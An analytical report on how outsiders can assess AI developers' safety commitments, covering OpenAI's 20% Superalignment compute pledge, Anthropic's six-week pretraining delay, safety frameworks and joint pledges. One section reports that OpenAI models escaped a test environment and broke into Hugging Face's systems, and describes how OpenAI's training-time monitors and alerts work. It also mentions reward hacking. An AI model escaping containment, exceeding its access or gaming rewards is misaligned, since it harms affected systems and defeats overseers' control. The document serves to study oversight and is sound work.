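# Independent assessment of AI developers' safety commitments when some are numbers and others are policies

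## What kinds of safety promise do AI developers make?

On 30 November 2026, two American AI companies made safety statements within a few hours of each other. Anthropic delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks, WPXI reported, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). OpenAI published two principles for the whole industry. One would limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but it includes no figure for the limit. Someone assessing both companies from outside would need a way to compare a number of weeks with a principle.

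A safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will do something, or refrain from doing something, for safety. The commitment is quantified if it includes a number, such as a percentage, a duration, a headcount or a sum of money. It is qualitative if the developer states it in words, as a policy, a procedure, a principle or a condition. One company can make many commitments of both kinds. The regulatory news service MLex reported that Anthropic had published a list of 72 voluntary commitments. Anthropic notes "considerable overlap" between the schemes it has joined, so the length of such a list is a poor measure of how much a company has promised.

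### The developers and the people who watch them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best in existence. They depend on compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models, which comes from very large numbers of specialised chips. Chip time used for a safety experiment cannot also go to a bigger model or to paying customers, so giving a share of compute to safety can count as a sacrifice.

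Training begins with pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge body of data. It is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and the one that Anthropic postponed. Training produces a set of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so much of what developers promise concerns preventing theft.

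Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve contain safeguards for released models and some provision for oversight. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Eight contain conditions for halting a model's development, as opposed to its release.

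The outsiders who assess these promises differ mainly in how much they can see. Academics and researchers at policy institutes work mostly from published documents. So do non-profit raters, who grade companies with a rubric, a written list of criteria with rules for awarding points on each. Journalists also draw on official filings and what employees tell them. Auditors check a company's conduct against a fixed standard, usually under a contract with that company. Evaluators test the models themselves and occasionally get wider access. For example, WPXI reported that Anthropic invited METR's researchers to review internal data and interview staff. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for a sustained period, with access close to an employee's.

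### Five types of promise

An input promise commits money, compute or people. Anthropic's staff transfers are of this type, though some had already happened when the company announced them. According to UA.News, dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were being transferred. These numbers don't show what the engineers will do in their new posts or who will do their old work.

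A time promise sets a waiting period. Besides the six weeks, Amodei announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on the essay, fairly objects that Anthropic alone decides which research is exempt.

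Under a threshold promise, a developer must have safeguard Y if its model can do X. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has two levels. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools they had in 2021. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A developer may give up very little under such a promise for years and then lose a product launch once a model crosses the threshold. An assessor who looks only at what a company has given up so far will therefore undervalue the promise.

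A procedural promise commits a developer to certain steps, such as tests, audits, disclosures or appointments. Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update the policy regularly, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. An outsider can answer yes or no to whether the company has filled the post, but that does not settle the harder question of whether the officer can stop anything.

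The last type is the principle, which states an aim or a limit but no steps for meeting it. For example, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. A principle can cover situations its drafters didn't foresee, but it can also be compatible with nearly anything. To find out whether it constrains a developer, an assessor has to look for decisions that it changed.

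A single document can combine numbers and policies, so these types of promise do not divide neatly between the two. Anthropic set a minimum delay of six weeks, but Amodei said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January, so the actual length depends on a judgement. OpenAI's principles contain no numerical limit, but the company proposed to base thresholds partly on perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text, and published its own progress on that measure.

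Safety frameworks also mix quantitative and qualitative commitments. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft deliberately chose "qualitative capability thresholds", arguing that they offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier risk is still at an early stage. Including a number does not make a commitment firm. For example, xAI's framework describes quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize", which leaves it free not to use them.

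### Joint promises from 2023 to 2026

Developers have also made promises together, usually at a government's request. In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. The commitments were mostly procedural. The companies said they would have people inside and outside the firm test models before release, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Researchers have since graded each company's compliance.

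The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced them at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, including Zhipu.ai of China and Mistral AI of France. The companies affirmed the practices of 2023, and each made a new promise to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

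The central clause committed each company to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model or system "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each company would explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable risk, assess whether a model had breached the thresholds, and monitor how close a model was to doing so. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

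This was the closest the industry had come to a joint promise to stop. How much it constrains a company depends on the thresholds, which each company sets for itself. The text calls for input from "trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate", but gives none of them a veto. Two companies could therefore both comply while tolerating very different levels of risk.

Other clauses also leave the companies discretion. The companies promised to assign "sufficient resources" to the work, but did not specify an amount or a share of their budgets, or name an outsider to judge what is sufficient. They promised public transparency about implementation, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing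 their models. A company could keep this promise by explaining that no outsider takes part. By December 2025 four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve published frameworks.

The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are looser still. King Charles III had gathered AI executives in September at Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, led the confidential discussions that followed. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them as a framework for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the launch at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

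One of the ten principles is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and the text also assigns developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Nobody has defined a test for "safe by design" or a scale for "proportionate". Some of the other wording is more specific. Humans must make any decision to kill or convict people, or to deny them care or liberty, and must do more than formally approve it. An outsider could recognise a breach of that requirement, for example if a hospital's AI system refused treatment and a clerk approved every refusal without reading it. The text also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems.

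Reports differ on whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cited the BBC in calling the companies signatories and said it was unclear whether the text was binding. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), no company formally signed, and royal sources treated the companies' help with the drafting and their presence at the launch as voluntary support. The dispute matters less than it might because the principles include no reporting duty or means of enforcement, so a signature would have committed a company to very little that anyone could check.

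At the launch, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, came closer to giving a number than the drafters had. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that he called for "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", or roughly ten times as much, for research on safety and security. He was describing what the field needs, though, and did not pledge any of it on his company's behalf.

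### How firmly a statement binds

Two promises with the same wording can have very different consequences if the developer breaks them. A promise is fully binding if someone else can enforce it through a law or a contract. California's Senate Bill 53 makes safety frameworks binding in this sense. METR quotes its requirement that a large frontier developer "write, implement, comply with" and publish one. The company still chooses much of what goes into the framework, so the law is only as demanding as the text the company writes. People also use "binding" more loosely. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments with deadlines that LaCasse called binding, though LaCasse added that any repercussions for missing them are unknown.

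Outside such laws, a safety framework is a policy that the developer can revise. Under the original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026 it released a substantially changed version 3.0. According to GovAI, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem, in that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do and not on any single company. Assessors who hold Anthropic to the 2023 text are therefore applying a different test from those who use the 2026 text. The Seoul commitments also allow companies' approaches to change, saying they "may evolve" provided that the companies give their reasons in public.

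There is a serious case for letting developers revise their safety commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared if-then commitments to an early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He argued that mature risk management could take decades to develop and that AI will advance in the meantime. He wanted critics to focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them, and on whether companies list open questions and eventually resolve them. But a company can also revise a rule because it is about to break it. Frequent revision may mean that a company is learning or that it is weakening its commitments. To tell which, an assessor needs the dated versions, the stated reasons for the changes, and some idea of which models were close to the old threshold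 when the company changed it.

An announced experiment is weaker than a policy, because the developer has said in advance that the experiment may end. Amodei called the 14-day waiting period an experiment. He described Anthropic's measures in general as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", which an assessor should record as a hope about future commitments.

A report of past action is not a promise, because it doesn't oblige the company to do the same again. OpenAI wrote that in September 2026 it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic reported that it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If true, such reports may be good evidence of how a company behaves under pressure.

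### What would have happened anyway

A developer may keep a promise in full without changing what it does. The baseline is what the developer would have done, or had planned to do, without the commitment. Additionality is the part of an action that happens only because of the commitment. For example, if someone vows to walk to work for five days, and a bus strike would have made them walk on four of those days anyway, the baseline is four walks and the additionality is one.

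The baseline for measuring an AI developer's delay is usually a private plan. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so the length of the delay rests on the company's own account of its start and end. The objection applies equally to OpenAI, whose statement gives neither the length of its September pause nor the schedule that the pause interrupted. The missing schedules are a reason to withhold judgment on how much each company sacrificed, but they are not evidence that either sacrificed nothing.

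### Input, conduct and outcome

An assessor can examine a promise at three points: input, conduct and outcome. Input is the staff, compute, money and time the developer devotes to safety. Conduct is what the developer does with these resources, including whether it runs the tests it promised and obeys its own thresholds. Outcome is whether an accident, a theft or a catastrophic misuse has become less likely.

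In Anthropic's security work, the engineers it moved are an input. The 18,000 repairs are conduct rather than an outcome, because a count of repairs does not show how serious the flaws were or how many remain. The outcome would be a lower chance that someone steals the weights. To estimate that, an assessor would need other evidence, such as a skilled team's attempts to break in before and after the repairs. In OpenAI's pause, the time it gave up is an input and the safety work it did in that time is conduct. Its statement includes no measurement of whether its models were safer when training resumed.

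Input and time promises mostly concern what developers put into safety work, while procedural and threshold promises mostly concern their conduct. Promises about outcomes are rare, and the closest thing to one is the way some companies define their thresholds. Google DeepMind, for instance, defines one threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the "expected harm at severe scale" that a model's help would add, compared with a world without generative AI. Nobody can observe expected harm directly, and because catastrophes are rare, a year without one is only weak evidence that the risk was low. The company therefore has to estimate the harm from tests in reference scenarios, and an outsider has to judge whether those tests were sound.

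## What does a share of computing power or a sum of money promise?

A developer that promises compute or money for safety usually gives one figure. To work out what the developer has committed itself to, an outsider needs the answers to five questions:

1. What is the denominator, the total of which the figure is a share?
2. Over what period will the developer spend it?
3. What is the baseline of existing or planned spending?
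4. Which work counts as safety work?
5. Who outside the company can check the spending?

The same questions arise when someone promises a tenth of their income to charity. They might mean income before or after tax, for one year or for life. They may already give 8%, in which case only 2% is new. They may count gifts to their own children's school, and others can't tell without seeing the receipts.

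### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

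The words "to date" limit the pledge to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. This was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post dropped the two words and described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which would make the pledge grow with the company. The summary at the top of OpenAI's own announcement keeps "to date" but leaves out the four-year period for the compute, giving four years only as the deadline for solving the problem. It is also unclear whether "secured" covers only chips OpenAI was already running or also chips it had ordered for later delivery.

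OpenAI was more precise about which work counted. The compute was for aligning superintelligence, and the company said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. But it did not reserve the compute for the new team, which it called its "chief basic research bet", and it expected many other teams to contribute.

The new team included members of OpenAI's previous alignment team, but the company did not say how much compute they were already using, so readers cannot tell from the announcement how much of the promised compute was an increase. OpenAI also did not name an outside checker or promise to report how much compute the work received.

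### How much compute is 20%?

OpenAI's promise can be read in two ways, because "compute" can mean a stock of chips or an amount of work done on them. If it means chips, OpenAI promised to dedicate a fifth of its July 2023 stock to alignment for four years. If it means work, the promise was for a fixed amount of computation, to be used over four years.

Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total compute in the next four years was 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units. These figures are invented to show the effect of rapid growth. Alignment research gets 20 units every year under the first reading and 20 units in all under the second, or 5 a year if OpenAI spreads them evenly. The table also shows what the research would get if OpenAI had promised 20% of each year's total.

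| Year | Total compute | 20 units in all | 20 units every year | 20% of each year's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 (20%) |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 (20%) |

By the fourth year, alignment's share has fallen to about 0.7% if it gets 20 units a year, and to about 0.2% if it gets 5. A reader relying on the newspaper's wording would expect 800 units over the four years, 40 times the minimum needed to honour the pledge.

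The timing can vary too. OpenAI could have provided 2 units in each of the first three years and 14 in the last. The total would still be 20 units, but the researchers would have had little to work with for the first three years.

There is a reasonable case for promising a fixed amount. OpenAI could not know in 2023 how much compute it would have in 2027, and a fifth of a leading developer's chips is a great deal for one research problem. A fixed amount is also easier to check, because the assessor needs the total for only one date. But alignment research has to keep up with the models, and an experiment on the latest model generally takes more compute as models get larger, so 20 units will be enough for fewer such experiments each year.

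### What the Superalignment team received

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. The company then disbanded their team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn (2024) gave a fuller account in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article that drew on six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below 20%. Between reviews, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra time on the company's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker model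 to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

The same article also reports that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The commitment was therefore as ambiguous inside the company as in public, and the team had no agreed figure to cite when managers refused its requests.

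There is good evidence that the team lacked compute, but it does not tell an outsider what share the team actually received. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Five sources said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said that the team had been short from the start. But all of them said that the team never received anything close to 20%, and Leike complained of a shortage under his own name.

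OpenAI has two possible defences against the charge that it broke its promise, but neither is strong. The first is that it promised the compute for work on a problem, not to a particular team, so other teams could have used some of it. But if they were using a large share for that work, OpenAI could have answered Kahn by giving the figure. The second is that the four years run until July 2027, so in May 2024 OpenAI could still have planned to provide most of the compute later. But OpenAI wanted a solution within four years, and compute that arrives in the last year comes too late for much of the research.

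The New Yorker revisited the departures of OpenAI's safety researchers in an April 2026 profile of Altman, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" did not fit much traditional AI safety work. He also said that some people wanted a leader who would never change his mind, but that he worked in a field where "things change extremely quickly". Rapid change is a fair reason to revise a research plan but a weaker reason to let a multi-year pledge of compute lapse, because researchers need such a pledge most when the company's other priorities change.

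### The pledge as Altman restated it

In August 2024, Altman reaffirmed the pledge in different terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI would dedicate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures.

The 2023 pledge applied to compute OpenAI had secured by a certain date, while the restatement applied to its computing resources in general, which would be a much larger total if it meant current resources. The restatement also dropped the four-year period and widened the purpose from aligning superintelligence to safety measures, a term that could include the work on current models that OpenAI had previously counted as additional.

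The wider purpose makes the promise easier to keep. Suppose a company uses 3% of its compute to study the alignment of superintelligence and 12% to test and filter its current products. It is 17 percentage points short of a 20% pledge for superintelligence alignment, but only 5 points short of a 20% pledge for safety in general. It can close most of the gap by changing the pledge's stated purpose, without reallocating any compute. An assessor should therefore treat the 2023 and 2024 statements as separate commitments and ask about each.

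### The cost of monitoring

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI published another figure of 20%, which has little to do with the earlier pledge. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then extended its monitoring of models during training and testing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that this monitoring uses computing power equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output rather than adjusting its weights.

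The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it generates. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and actions as a whole. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

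The 20% is a share of only the inference that OpenAI monitors. In August, this included reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and evaluations when they used tools and a model at or above the level of one called Sol. For Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, it included all inference with tools. OpenAI said the share varies substantially between workloads, so 20% is a rough average.

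Some coverage of OpenAI's safety monitoring left out what its 20% overhead was measured against. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, explained that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of what it covers, and reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for it. The Next Web later mentioned only "a 20% compute overhead on safety monitoring" in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power.

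A hypothetical company has 1,000 units of compute and monitors 200 of them, at an overhead of 20%. Monitoring then uses 40 units, or 4% of the company's compute. If the company extends the same monitoring to 500 units, monitoring uses 100 units, or 10% of its compute, although the published overhead is still 20%.

OpenAI has since widened its coverage. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November it was monitoring frontier models across most internal and external deployment, including every internal deployment that uses tools. This larger base needs a new estimate in place of the August percentage, because monitoring a customer's short question may take proportionally more or less computing power than monitoring an agent that writes code for hours.

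### Compute moved to safety

In September 2026 Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the figure for compute the company had moved to safety was 5–10%. This figure is more like the Superalignment pledge than the monitoring overhead is, because it describes a choice about how to divide resources. However, Chen was reporting past action, not making a promise.

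An assessor has to know whether the figure is a share of all OpenAI's compute or only of the compute it uses for research. If research uses half the compute, 10% of research compute is only 5% of the whole. The word "moved" is also ambiguous. If safety work already had 4%, moving another 5–10% to it would bring its share to 9–14%, but if 5–10% is the new level, the increase was only 1–6 percentage points.

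Giving safety 5–10% of compute could more than fulfil OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment pledge and still fall well short of the 2024 restatement, provided that the work counts as superintelligence alignment. In the invented example above, OpenAI has 2,700 units in the year starting July 2026, the fourth after the pledge, so safety would receive 135–270 units. That is about 7 to 13 times the 20 units that the smallest reading of the pledge requires over all four years, but only a quarter to a half of 20% of that year's compute.

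That proviso is hard to apply, because some research serves both safety and capability. In 2023 OpenAI's plan for aligning superintelligence was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that such a system could also do safety or alignment research. A company could count the compute used to build it as safety spending, capability spending or some of each, and that choice could change its safety share more than any reallocation of chips.

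Smaller projects can also be hard to classify as safety work. OpenAI is training its models to stop reward hacking, which is getting high rewards in training without doing the task as intended. Reducing reward hacking makes a model safer, but it also makes it a better product. Assessors could ask developers to report this kind of work separately. They would still disagree about how much of it to count as safety work, but they could see how much the disagreement affects the total.

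### Why the two percentages do not add up

The 20% for monitoring and the 5–10% for safety can't be added to conclude that OpenAI gives 25–30% of its compute to safety, because they are percentages of different amounts. In the invented company with 1,000 units of compute, monitoring 200 units takes 40 units, and moving 5–10% of all compute to safety takes 50–100. If these are separate, safety gets 90–140 units, or 9–14% of the total. If the compute moved to safety includes monitoring, safety gets only 5–10%.

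There is some reason to expect an overlap. In August, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, in an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to both alignment research and its new monitoring systems. OpenAI would have to clarify whether Chen's figure covers both.

Even with a common denominator, a higher figure would mean different things for monitoring and research. Monitoring is ongoing work, and the compute it needs rises when the company uses its models more and falls when engineers find a more efficient way to detect the same misbehaviour. A company that cut its monitoring overhead from 20% to 10% without missing more incidents would have improved its safety work. Research compute is closer to an investment, since its results may help with future models and with other companies' models. A cut in research compute could also reflect greater efficiency,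 but it more likely means that researchers run fewer experiments.

For the same reason, an assessor can't rank one developer's overhead against another's research share. A company that reports 20% for monitoring may use less compute than one that reports 5% for research, or much more. The assessor would have to convert both percentages into amounts of compute and then decide how much each kind of work is worth.

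### What happens to the rest of the compute

The share of resources a company gives to safety does not show what the company gave up. On 7 August 2026, for example, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI found that in the following week, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

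These percentages allow an estimate of the net effect. If Astra-class models had 100 units before the restriction, they lost about 59. The other models gained about 50 units, a 17.2% increase, so they must have started with about 293. Total allocation therefore fell from about 393 units to 384, or roughly 2%. An outsider who knew only about the 59.2% fall would greatly overestimate how much training OpenAI had given up.

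The Next Web concluded that the compute "moved rather than stopped", and took this as evidence that a safety restriction achieves little even inside a company that wants it to work. The compute did move, but that judgement of the restriction is too harsh. OpenAI imposed it to keep a possibly dangerous model out of insecure environments, and moving the chips to other models is compatible with that aim. The data also cover only one week and one kind of training. They do show that an assessor who wants to measure what a developer gave up has to check what the compute was used for next.

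A company that moves compute to safety gives up little if the chips would otherwise have been idle, or if its capability researchers quickly get replacement chips. The safety researchers still have more to work with, so an assessor who cares about the research itself should count the compute in full. An assessor who wants to know how much the company sacrificed should subtract the compute it would not have used or has replaced.

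### Sums of money

Money is easier to add up than compute, but a sum without a period is as ambiguous as a percentage without a denominator. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed $25 billion with no time frame and has also given a figure of $1 billion for one year. Spending the $25 billion would take five years at $5 billion a year, or 25 years at $1 billion a year. An outsider can check the $1 billion after twelve months, but the larger commitment is weaker in this respect because it has no deadline for the foundation to miss.

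The foundation also funds other causes, such as health, so neither sum is a safety budget. Its grants do not take chips away from OpenAI's products the way an internal transfer of compute can. The grants may do a great deal of good, but they are weak evidence of what the company will give up when safety and a product launch compete for the same resources.

OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute, is well under a thousandth of $25 billion. But it is a clearer commitment, because the amount, purpose and recipient are known, and the recipient can confirm that the money arrived. It also pays for research by people who don't work for OpenAI, and the company does not control their results.

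A developer can also express compute as money, but the figure depends on which price it uses. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day "at API prices", the prices that outside customers pay. Running the models may cost OpenAI less. A developer that donates $1 million of compute at customer prices may therefore give up less than one that donates $1 million in cash, unless it had paying customers waiting for the same chips.

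### A third of the research budget

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other experts called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A common minimum would let an assessor apply the same test to every developer. It would also grow with the developer's budget, unlike the 20% of compute "to date" in OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

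A research budget includes salaries as well as chips, so a share of it is not comparable with a share of compute. Suppose a company spends 60% of its research budget on compute and 40% on staff, and safety gets a tenth of the compute and half of the staff. Safety then receives 6% of the budget through compute and 20% through salaries, for a total of 26%. Someone who saw only the compute figure would think the company was very far from spending a third of its budget on safety. If a company gave its safety teams plenty of chips but few people, the compute figure could instead make safety's share of the budget look too large.

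The main objection to the proposal is that the proportion a company spends on safety doesn't measure how safe it is. A company could spend a third of its budget on poor research, or relabel product work to reach the target. Another could discover a cheap and effective safeguard, spend less and fall below the minimum. The right amount also depends on the danger, and a developer whose models can break out of their test environments may need to spend more than a third for a while. This objection is sound, but a minimum can still be useful because research on hard problems needs staff and chips, and Kahn's account of the Superalignment team shows what can happen when researchers have to ask for them every quarter.

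## What does a delay or a transfer of staff promise?

To measure a delay, an assessor needs to know when the developer planned to start and when it did. To measure a transfer of staff, the assessor needs to know how many people worked on safety before and after it. Developers usually publish only the difference, such as six weeks or 100 engineers. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work in the second half of 2026, and each left out some of the information an outsider would need to judge the size of the slowdown.

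### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

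The only firm figure is the six-week minimum, and moving the start from November to January could mean a delay of up to 13 weeks. If Anthropic had planned to start on 30 November, a six-week delay would take it to 11 January. The delay would be longest if it had planned to start on 1 November and starts on 31 January.

Anthropic postponed only a pretraining run. It continued small-scale research and development, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It also kept releasing models it had already trained. Tech Trenches lists one release on 22 September and two on 9 November, though it adds that Anthropic is keeping some newer models from general release until it has better classifiers, which are programs that detect misuse. The releases are consistent with the announcement, but they mean customers will see no sign of the delay for months, if ever.

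Delaying the start of a training run may delay its finish by less, or not at all. Suppose the run would have taken 16 weeks on the chips available in November, but by January the company has enough extra chips to do it in 12. A six-week delay at the start then becomes a two-week delay at the end. Small experiments during the wait could shorten the run further by showing researchers how to train more efficiently. An assessor who wants to know how soon a more capable model will exist should therefore ask about the finishing date. The starting date matters more for judging whether Anthropic had protected its weights before there was a new model to steal.

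Anthropic will decide in January whether it has made enough progress to begin, which is the least observable part of the promise. Amodei's willingness to wait longer could make the delay more valuable than a fixed six weeks, but only if some result could lead the company to wait. An outsider could ask Anthropic to write down before January which security tests the new system must pass, and to publish the results afterwards.

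### A plan that outsiders did not see

The critics' main argument is that the baseline for the delay is hard to check, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the November plan. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders won't see pretraining begin either, so the actual start will be just as hard to check.

The unseen plan would be a problem even if everyone at the company were honest, because a large project rarely has just one planned date. Suppose managers set a target of 1 November for starting training, engineers privately expect to be ready on 1 December, and training begins on 5 January. The delay is a little over nine weeks measured from the managers' target, but only five weeks measured from the engineers' forecast. The company could truthfully announce a nine-week delay, even though training would not have started in the first four of those weeks anyway.

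The reason for a delay can be as hard to check as its length. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that after OpenAI announced a pause in August, some Chinese internet users suggested "safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that was going badly. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company paused for safety or because training was going badly. The same doubt applies to Anthropic, since any company can have late chips or a disappointing training recipe.

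These are good reasons to call the length of Anthropic's delay unverified, but they don't show that the delay was short or that the company invented it. Tech Trenches also goes too far in claiming that nobody else could audit the calendar. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, Anthropic gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could look for a plan that predates the decision, check when the company had reserved chips for the run, and confirm the November date without publishing the schedule. Anthropic would have to allow this, and the evaluator would have to be free to contradict the company's account.

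### What the prospectus establishes

Some evidence predates the essay. Anthropic had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sold shares to the public in November. It filed on 26 October, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) linked to the SEC's copy the next day.

In a passage quoted by Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining its next base model by "more than a month" so that it could first make the weights harder to steal. The passage is in the risk factors section, where a company lists what could harm its business. Anthropic also warned there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue.

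Anthropic described a delay in the filing five weeks before Amodei's essay, and a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. For this reason, even Tech Trenches, which is hostile to the company, accepts that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic also reported the decision before November began, which makes it less likely that the company let November pass and then relabelled a missed date as a safety measure. It could still have known by October that it would be late, so the filing doesn't rule out that explanation.

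The passage leaves a good deal open, however:

- **The original date.** Anthropic disclosed the approximate length of the delay but not the date from which it was counting, so the baseline is still unknown.
- **The six weeks.** A delay of five weeks would also be "more than a month". The filing is consistent with Amodei's figure but does not confirm it.
- **The delay itself.** On 26 October the planned start was still in the future. Anthropic was reporting a decision to wait, and investors could not yet know whether it would carry the decision out.
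- **The purpose.** The prospectus mentions theft of the weights, while the essay mentions alignment as well. Anthropic may have added a purpose in November or left one out in October.
- **The cost.** Companies have a legal incentive to list anything that might hurt investors, so a warning that safety measures "could" slow progress is weak evidence that they did so by much.

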